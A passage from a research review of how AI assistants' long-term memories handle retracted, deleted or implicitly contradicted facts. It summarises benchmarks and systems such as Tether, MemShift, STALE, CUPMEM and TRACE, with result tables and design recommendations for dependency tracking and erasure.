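All of this requires a record of which memories depend on which others, and most deployed memories don't keep one. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the consequences for an agent that publishes software, datasets and other objects. Before publishing an object, the agent can either check it or rely on its memory that the object passed an earlier check. An object passes only if everything it is built on passes. In the simulated histories, a user might report that a signing key has been revoked without naming the libraries that depend on it, then ask the agent some sessions later to publish one of those libraries. The agent's memory still lists the library as having passed, which was true when the agent recorded it.

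The table covers 1,364 decisions about objects that were failing because of a fault in something they relied on. The number of checks is an average over all 2,903 decisions.

| What the agent relied on | Failing objects published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, no links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
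| Separate facts, but distrust every older verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether, which records what each verdict rests on | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| No memory, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |

When the agent reaches a verdict, Tether, the researchers' own system, records links to the reasons for it while they are still available. Before each request, Tether follows these links through the whole store and presents a verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on no longer holds. Following the links took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and recording them increased the tokens used to maintain the memory by 21%.

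The agent with separate facts often couldn't tell that anything was wrong. When it skipped the check and its search results didn't mention the failed item, it published 645 of 657 failing objects. But it also published 199 of 318 when the results did mention the failed item, so better search would solve only part of the problem.

Distrusting everything after a failure was as safe as following the links, but the agent then repeated checks it didn't need. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the loss from such a reset in a small example. An agent remembers that one project is complete and that another has a valid audit receipt, and a joint release needs both. If the receipt becomes invalid and the agent follows its old plan, its average loss is 1/4, on a scale where 1 means getting every decision wrong. Resetting its memory of both projects lowers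 the loss to 1/8, because it still sometimes repeats finished work, and correcting only its memory of the receipt lowers the loss to 0.

Tether is weak at recording the links. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the user sometimes explained what an object was built on in one session and the agent checked the object in another. The share of failing objects that the agent published rose from 0.6% to 9.4% when the explanation came before the check, and to 22.1% when it came after. The agent published one of the 370 failing objects whose whole chain was in memory, compared with 40 of the 81 whose chain was missing a link.

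This will probably be harder with preference memories. Software has lists of its components, but few users explain which of their preferences depend on which, and the experiment didn't test links that a system has to infer. Checking a preference also means asking the user. Tether's agent ran about two and a half checks per request, which is fine for a program but far too many questions to put to a person. For minor preferences, an assistant could give an unsettled entry less weight and save its questions for entries that matter.

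### Whether following the links improves answers

*PACMI* tests dependency links on material closer to a preference memory. Each of its 100 cases contains six memories, three of which form a chain: a fact, a claim that the fact supports, and a decision based on the claim. A chain might be "vegetarian", "needs a vegetarian meal on flights" and "ordered a vegetarian meal for the Lisbon flight". New evidence then replaces the first fact. Each case has three questions: one about the present, one about the past, and one that wrongly assumes the old fact still holds, such as "Since I'm vegetarian, what should I order?"

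PACMI made three errors on the 300 questions, and the best comparison system made 29. All of these errors were on the 100 questions with an outdated assumption. But the links may have contributed little. When the researchers stopped PACMI from passing changes down the chain, it made 11 errors instead of three, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). Removing a separate step that looks for outdated assumptions in the question raised the errors on those 100 questions from three to 50. That step needs a model call for every question, so PACMI made 400 supporting calls, while the comparison systems made at most 100.

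The small effect of the links isn't surprising. Each case had only six memories plus the new evidence, and the model saw up to five entries, so it could usually see the evidence without the links. In Wang and colleagues' longer histories, the failure and its consequences were too far apart for a model to do this, and the links made a very large difference. PACMI also received the correct links, so its results don't show how well a system could find them.

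Neither PACMI nor Tether would handle (c) correctly. Both lower an entry's standing when any of its supports fails, without checking whether another support is enough. This is right for a library, which needs all its components, but a preference often has several independent supports. PACMI's benchmark contains no entry that should survive the loss of a support, so a system that withdraws too much is not penalized.

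### Dropping the conclusion along with the reason

A developer might rely on the language model to notice that (b) still supports (c). *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on this kind of judgement. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice in the half of cases where B also has the highest score, but in the rest the model should switch to the candidate who does.

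Before the withdrawal, the models always made the right choice. Afterward, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same because another good reason still supported it. In some of their written explanations, the models appeared to rule B out and compare only the other two candidates. In those cases, they treated "I withdraw the claim that B has priority", which only removes a reason for choosing B, as though it meant "don't choose B".

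Two tests of logical inference showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 30.9% and 28.6% when the answer should stay the same. On a test of tracking changing situations, accuracy was instead higher when the answer should stay the same (64.5%) than when it should change (56.4%).

| Remedy, on the task with candidates | Accuracy when the answer should stay |
|---|---|
| Write a short reason before answering (ten models) | from 46.7% to 74.5% |
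| Instruct the model to review the remaining evidence (five models) | from 54.9% to 63.5% |
| Train the model on the same task (five models) | from 54.9% to 99.4% |

The training raised accuracy on the other three tests by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do much better. Still, the experiment is a good reason for a developer to have a program track supports. If (a) is removed and (b) remains, the program can keep (c) without asking a model to reconsider it.

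### Noticing a deletion and repairing the entry

The system has to work out a new value for some derived entries, rather than keep or delete them. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this repair separately from noticing that something has changed. Its benchmark simulates a year of a person's emails, calendar entries and other records, from which a memory derives 48 items. Most are simple facts, such as the person's diet. Six follow the person's own definitions, such as "important contacts", meaning people with whom they had at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

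After a change, the share of affected items that a memory gets right is (1 − m)r + ma, where m is the share of changes it fails to detect, r is its accuracy on the items it detected and derived again, and a is its accuracy on the rest. Two memories can therefore have similar scores for different reasons. When the user changed a definition, a memory that detected no changes got 7.5% of the affected definition items right, while one that detected nearly every change got 6.7%, because its model derived the new values badly.

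Deletion is the test closest to taking a statement back. The researchers deleted the records behind half of certain items, after which the right response was usually to say that the answer was no longer known. They built a reference memory in four versions and scored each on the items whose right answer had changed:

| | Model derives the new value | Program computes it exactly where possible |
|---|---|---|
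| Memory doesn't notice the deletion | 9.0% | 18.8% |
| Memory notices the deletion | 58.2% | 73.1% |

Most of the improvement came from noticing outdated entries. A system that stored no conclusions and searched the surviving records for each question scored 71.3% on items that had changed, almost as high as the best version, because it had no outdated entries to repeat. Storing conclusions helped when the records behind them hadn't been withdrawn. On unchanged items, the best version got 88.4% right, compared with 64.8% for the system that stored none.

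The six existing systems did poorly in a similar test with three-month histories. After deletions, the best of them, HippoRAG 2, got 47.4% of the changed items right, while Mem0 got 44.7%, MemOS 42.1% and A-Mem 34.2%. Simple search over the surviving records got 60.3%. The release of Mem0 that Xu and colleagues tested was append-only. When they modified it to invalidate entries whose source record was gone, its accuracy on the simple facts rose by 35.9 percentage points. Linking each entry to its source is therefore worthwhile even if the system doesn't track longer chains.

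Repairing the definition items was much harder. After a deletion, Qwen3.5-9B, the small model used in the main experiment, derived only 11.8% of the changed ones correctly. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 91.8% in a related test in which records changed, but only when it could read every relevant record. That took up to 44,357 tokens for one item. Programs that the small model wrote took less compute to rerun and were usually more accurate on definitions, but after deletions they often returned values for records that no longer existed.

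When a user takes a statement back, the system has to recompute some entries in its preference memory. Suppose "favourite restaurants" means places the user has visited at least three times. If the user says that two of the bookings were for a colleague, the system has to count again, which it can do without a model if it has stored the rule and the bookings. For an entry such as "can handle a hot curry", the system only has to check whether something else in memory still supports it.

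### Keeping a history or erasing it

The PACMI experiment gives another reason to keep old values instead of overwriting them. A system that rewrote its memories in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which kept the old text, answered all of them correctly. A dated record also suits a user who wants the assistant to stop believing something, provided that the memory distinguishes corrections from changes. But a user who wants the statement erased is asking the assistant to remove that record.

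If Memory Bank responds to S5 by editing the entry to "doesn't like spicy food", the old text can stay in the version history for a year by default. If it deletes the entry instead, the old text remains accessible for up to 48 hours. A short recovery period is reasonable protection against mistakes, as long as the user knows about it, but a year is too long for someone who asked for deletion. The developer should therefore delete the old entry and create a new one for the opposite belief.

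Derived entries can also give away what the user wanted erased. Xu and colleagues included cases in which a person revoked an agent's consent to use their data, and every memory they measured that stored derived items still leaked information afterwards. To prevent this, a system should work in the following order:

1. Find everything derived from the statement while the links still exist.
2. Delete the entries that have no other sufficient support.
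3. Rewrite the others from their remaining supports, since "loves spicy food and can handle a hot curry" would preserve the erased statement.
4. Delete the statement itself, including the original message and any saved versions.

A background process that rereads old chats could extract "likes spicy food" from the original message again. In S5, the new entry "doesn't like spicy food" gives the system a reason to reject the extracted preference. If a user asks only for erasure, there is no such entry. The system also can't add a note saying "don't store that this user likes spicy food", because the note would itself record the statement.

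"Forget" often just means "disregard", so in response to S5 the assistant should stop using the old entry and store the opposite. It can then ask, "Do you also want me to delete what you said before?" If the user had said "delete", it wouldn't need to ask.

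## Whether a system can tell that statements conflict

Users sometimes identify the entry that has to change, either directly ("Forget what I said about spicy food") or almost directly ("I eat meat again"). Often they are much less explicit. Someone who has stopped being vegetarian may never say so and just ask how long to rest a brisket. The assistant has to notice that this question bears on the entry "vegetarian" before it can apply any rule about which entries to give up.

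### What the postulates take for granted

The AGM postulates all depend on which statements follow from others. Vacuity, for instance, applies only when the new statement contradicts nothing in memory. Logic uses a fixed consequence relation to determine this, while a preference memory relies on a language model's judgement.

If the model misses a conflict, the system adds the new entry and keeps the old one, which is what vacuity requires when there is no conflict. The memory then contains a contradiction even though the system followed its rule. If the model reports a conflict that doesn't exist, for instance between the steakhouse booking and the vegetarian diet, the system gives up a belief for no reason and violates vacuity. A proof about the revision rule covers neither mistake. Kumiho's proofs, for example, assume that the item a new statement is about has already been identified.

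Many statements conflict only given certain facts about the world. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling. The researchers call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. First, an earlier message supports a belief b, and a later message m implies that b is false given world knowledge W (m ⊨_W ¬b). Second, no message after the first, including m, explicitly says that b has stopped being true.

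World knowledge is harder to fit into the AGM framework than this formula suggests. Suppose the memory contains only "cycles to work". Learning "has a broken leg" doesn't logically contradict that, so vacuity requires the memory to keep the entry, and an assistant that went on suggesting bike routes could satisfy all eight postulates. We could assume the assistant has an unstated belief that the user's legs are fine. The news contradicts that belief, and a plausibility order could then rank "broken leg, doesn't cycle" above "broken leg, cycles". But Parikh's condition, which protects the nut allergy, also prevents this update, because it treats legs and commuting as separate subjects and requires news about one to leave beliefs about the other unchanged.

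The memory therefore needs a premise that connects the two subjects, such as "people with a broken leg don't cycle to work". When the user reports a broken leg, the system must then drop either the premise or the cycling entry. It should be able to drop the premise because there are exceptions, such as people who ride hand-powered tricycles. The language model has to supply such premises when they matter.

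### Conflicts that nobody states

When a conflict is explicit, a simple rule can do as well as an elaborate one. *TEPA* (2026) compares several memory systems on 300 questions about facts that a later statement directly replaces. Keeping the latest value scored 89.0%, the same as the paper's own method, while an append-only memory scored 58.3%. *StateFuse* (2026) reports that four ways of storing conflicting values, including keeping only the latest, all scored 97.5% on 282 similar questions.

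Chao and colleagues published the STALE benchmark in May 2026 to test unstated conflicts. Language models wrote its 400 scenarios, and human experts checked and edited them. Each scenario places two conflicting messages in a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens long. In half the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half have knock-on conflicts, where a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as with the leg and the commute.

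The researchers ask three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

- A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- A presupposing question takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- An advice question mentions neither message but depends on the new one, for example by requesting a commuting plan for the week.

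The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. The first four read the chat history directly, though GPT-4o-mini's copy was shortened to fit its context window. The others are memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Conflict and question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Zep | Mem0 | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, direct | 30.0 | 35.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
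| Same attribute, presupposing | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same attribute, advice | 11.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Knock-on, direct | 9.5 | 9.0 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
| Knock-on, presupposing | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Knock-on, advice | 1.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 55.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 8.7 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

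Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among existing models, at 55.2%. When both messages concerned the same attribute, it answered 92% of direct questions correctly but only 30% of presupposing ones. It could evidently recognise most of these conflicts, but it often failed to check the user's premise when it had a task to do. A developer who tests an assistant by asking "Am I still vegetarian?" will therefore overestimate how well it handles "Since I'm vegetarian, what should I order?"

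Four of the five existing memory frameworks scored below 10%. All five ran on GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% without any framework, so the low scores partly reflect a weak model, but adding a framework didn't make up for the model's weakness.

The scenarios are deliberately hard. For knock-on conflicts, Chao and colleagues told the model that wrote the scenarios to act as "an award-winning mystery novelist" who plants clues in casual dialogue. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after the dry heat drove it indoors. The intended conclusion is that the user has moved, though they could be on holiday. The scores therefore don't show how often an assistant would miss a conflict in ordinary conversation.

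STALE also measures only missed conflicts. In every scenario the old belief has stopped being true, so an assistant that answered "That may have changed" to all 400 direct questions would get them all right. The same assistant would serve a user badly by doubting facts that are still true, such as a nut allergy.

### Two revisions in a hundred

Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing frameworks, to find out where it failed. When a new message arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most similar entries and judged whether they needed changing. The outdated entry was among the three in 60.5% of cases, and LightMem judged that 3.3% of those entries needed an update:

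0.605 × 0.033 ≈ 0.020

LightMem revised its memory in about 2% of conflicts, or roughly eight of the 400 scenarios. Retrieving the outdated entry every time, with the same judgement, would have raised that rate to only 3.3%. Perfect judgement with the same search would have raised it to 60.5%.

Both entries therefore usually stayed in memory, and the model had to choose between them when it answered. For direct questions, the search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but it ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time and the new evidence first 5.2% of the time. Even when the new evidence was in the results, LightMem failed 56.1% of direct questions, 99.0% of presupposing ones and 78.6% of requests for advice. Mem0's current design also leaves the answering model to resolve conflicts, and its score of about a third on BEAM's contradiction questions suggests that the problem isn't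 confined to LightMem.

### CUPMEM's four verdicts

CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, makes the model judge conflicts explicitly when new information arrives. It sorts entries into 33 slots, such as the user's current commute or state of health, and processes a message in stages:

1. It extracts changes in the user's circumstances and assigns each to a slot. The broken leg goes under health.
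2. It compares each change with the entries in the same slot.
3. A model predicts which other slots the change might affect. A leg injury might affect the commute, so CUPMEM retrieves the entries there too, along with a limited number from the rest of the memory.
4. The model gives a verdict on each old entry that might be out of date.

The third stage supplies the connection between legs and commuting that a purely logical system would need as a premise. The four verdicts correspond loosely to operations from belief revision:

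| Verdict | What happens to the old entry | Closest operation |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | It stays in use. | no change |
| REPLACE | A new value takes its place. | revision |
| STALE | The system archives it as history. | contraction |
| UNKNOWN | The system stops relying on it and marks the current value as unknown. | contraction |

UNKNOWN is useful in the cyclist's case because a user with a broken leg can't ride a bike, but the injury doesn't determine whether they now take a bus or a taxi.

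When CUPMEM receives a question, it identifies what the question presupposes and checks this against the verdicts. It relies only on entries still in use and treats archived ones as history.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The same model missed most conflicts when it read both statements within a long chat history, but caught most of them when CUPMEM prompted it to compare specific pairs. Part of the original failure was therefore that nothing had prompted the comparison, which supports checking for conflicts when writing to memory. But CUPMEM also changed how the model answers questions, and its check on presuppositions could account for much of the rise from 0% to over 75% on questions that contain them. The overall score doesn't separate the two effects. CUPMEM also scored only 32% and 43% on advice, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system.

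CUPMEM's design would need changes to handle preferences. It has no slot for diet, and its preference slots can each hold several values at once, so "vegetarian" and "eats meat" could both stay in use unless the model detected the conflict. Some changes are also temporary. A user who stops cycling because of a broken leg may still like cycling, and the leg will heal. The assistant should keep the liking in memory, suspend only the habit, and ask about it after a couple of months. STALE doesn't test this, because each of its questions is set at a time when the new circumstances still apply.

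Chao and colleagues didn't test any postulates either. They didn't check whether unrelated entries survived a change, as vacuity and relevance require, or whether a reworded message produced the same verdict. CUPMEM could have archived a nut allergy every time a user changed their diet and still scored just as high on STALE.

### Longer chains

Each STALE scenario contains one change and one outdated belief, but in a real memory one change can make several beliefs outdated. If a user moves from Leeds to Lisbon, the stored beliefs about their usual gym, the Tuesday class there and the early dinner before it are all out of date.

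Truth maintenance systems handle such chains well, but *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* points out that they are given the dependencies, whereas a memory has to discover them in conversation. The paper's system, StateGraph, first looks for pairs of entries that might be connected, for example because they concern the same event or because the user said "so" or "that way". It then asks a model whether the second entry would still hold if the first stopped being true and everything else stayed the same. The dependency is strict if the answer is no, and weak if the first entry only adds support or its loss leaves the second in doubt. If the second entry would be unaffected, the two are merely related. This test separates the allergy from the diet even though both concern food.

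When an entry fails, StateGraph withdraws the entries that strictly depend on it, unless something else in memory still supports them. If the dependency is weak and no other support remains, it marks the dependent entry as uncertain. On 50 cases written by the researchers, StateGraph identified the affected entries better than a reimplementation of CUPMEM. Its lead on a combined measure of missed and wrongly flagged entries was 6.9 percentage points when the effect was one step away and 26.0 points at three or more steps. The set of cases is small, but it makes sense that the gap grows with distance. If a model recognises each step 90% of the time, with independent errors, it follows a three-step chain only 73% of the time.

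### Finding the entry to compare

A model can't detect a conflict with an entry that isn't in its input. Searching for opposite words doesn't help much. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a detector that relied on wording found only 18.1% of the memories that contained a conflict, because many conflicts depend on timing, context or source.

Matching statements by similarity of meaning works better, but it is less reliable when names vary. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory systems on real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. One system overwrote an old statement whenever a new one was similar enough, and its search then ranked the current fact first for 85.9% of 468 test questions. When later statements shortened the names, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard", the figure fell to 51.3%. A system given the correct groupings of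 statements fell only from 97.9% to 82.7%, so much of the first system's loss came from failing to match statements.

ERASE has a model review the five stored statements closest to each new one. With the stronger of two models, it ranked the current fact first 95.3% of the time when statements used full names, but 71.3% when they used shortened ones. Accuracy fell because the outdated statement was often not among the five. Names matter less in a preference memory, where nearly every entry is about the same user, but the review could still miss conflicts such as "broke my leg" and "cycles to work", which differ much more in wording than two versions of a name.

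Recognising a conflict doesn't help if the search doesn't use the result. In Murshed's test, Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as ended, but its default search still returned them, though its documentation describes current facts as the default. The search ranked the current fact first 34.7% of the time as installed, and 83.3% of the time when Murshed changed it to prioritise facts still marked as valid.

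### The cost of false alarms

A system can miss fewer conflicts by treating more new statements as possible conflicts. The reference memory built by Xu and colleagues detected nearly every change because it treated any new record in a source as a possible change, so it also reworked over 99% of the items that hadn't changed. That does little harm if a program can recompute an item exactly, but a model that rewrites an entry about an allergy may get it wrong. ERASE, when Murshed ran it with the smaller model, deleted facts about people the new statement hadn't mentioned. Afterwards, the search results contained no version of 13.3% of the facts.

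Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, measured false alarms in a system that checks an assistant's draft answer before the user sees it. An early version judged that 36.7% of ordinary questions on one benchmark involved outdated information, though some of these may have been real changes. A later version accepted a change only if it had two dated quotations from the user's history, with the new one later than the old one. On a separate test, it wrongly flagged 0% to 5% of cases, depending on their type, and still caught 87.5% of real changes.

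The later version could also ask users to confirm uncertain information, but it did so too often. It rewrote 80% of answers in cases without conflict, mostly to add these questions, and model judges rated 56% to 94% of the questions unnecessary. When the researchers limited it to correcting answers, it rewrote 3%, and its STALE score fell by only 1.3 points, to 72.3%.

### Whether better models will make the problem disappear

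Companies have since replaced the models that Chao and colleagues tested, and judgements such as recognising that a broken leg rules out cycling improve with better models. Two later studies tested other models, some of them newer, on STALE. Sun and He used Claude Sonnet 5 to write answers and GPT-5.5 to find and correct outdated assumptions in them. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, adapted the 200 knock-on scenarios to an AI agent that leaves a team of agents, misses part of the conversation, and returns with memories that may be out of date. Their system, also called TRACE, first lists later events that might affect an old memory, then has a model check the memory against each event.

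| Test | Model writing the answers | Without conflict checks | With conflict checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and He, all 400 scenarios | Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 73.6% |
| Xiong and colleagues, 200 knock-on scenarios | Qwen3.5-122B | 28.3% | 52.3% |
| the same | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| the same | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.1% | 54.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% without checks, far above the 46.0% that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, averaged on knock-on conflicts in the original test. But the two tests used different judges and gave the models different material to read, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models. The other two models in Xiong and colleagues' study did poorly without checks, as did Claude Sonnet 5 in Sun and He's. Every model improved considerably when the system explicitly looked for conflicts.

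Xiong and colleagues also tested how much detection mattered to the rest of their system. With Qwen, TRACE proposed 5,610 possible conflicts and confirmed 385 of them. When they removed only this step, the score fell from 52.3% to 26.5%, slightly below the score of the memory without checks. On a subset of 60 scenarios with the same model, CUPMEM scored 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but it used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE. Careful checking clearly helps, but the number of tokens it uses may discourage companies from doing it for every message.

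These results also qualify the case for deciding at the time of writing to memory. Sun and He left the stored memory unchanged and still reached 73.6% by checking each answer just before sending it. Their models were much stronger than CUPMEM's, so the scores don't show which time is better, but they do show that explicit comparison can work at either time.

Even a strong model's ability to detect conflicts depends on how the system asks it to check. GPT-5.5 identified the outdated assumption behind an answer 88% of the time for direct questions and every time for questions containing a presupposition, but only 38% of the time for advice. Sun and He attribute the low rate for advice to assumptions the draft doesn't state. A list of weekend ideas may depend on the user living in Seattle without mentioning Seattle, so a model that checks the draft's claims one by one finds nothing to correct.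 Adding examples and instructions to reason step by step reduced the rate for advice to 13%. Starting from the facts that had changed and checking the draft against each of them worked better.

None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which may well judge a pair of statements almost perfectly. Better judgement would help most with long chains, since a model that recognises 99% of single steps would follow a three-step chain 97% of the time. The system would still need to find the right pair, and Sun and He's search returned both the old and the new statement only 58% of the time. Comparing every entry with every other avoids the search, but 500 entries form 124,750 pairs. A model with a large enough context window could read the whole history instead, although most of the models in the original test did so and still failed.

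Whether two statements conflict can also depend on facts the user hasn't revealed. In one case from Xiong and colleagues, a user at first prefers familiar places and predictable outings, then describes wandering through unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. TRACE retrieved both statements, did not confirm a conflict, and answered all three questions wrongly according to the benchmark. But a person can enjoy both kinds of outing. The brisket question is similar, since a vegetarian might be cooking for guests. A better model would recognise that either is possible and ask, "Are you eating meat again, or is this for someone else?"
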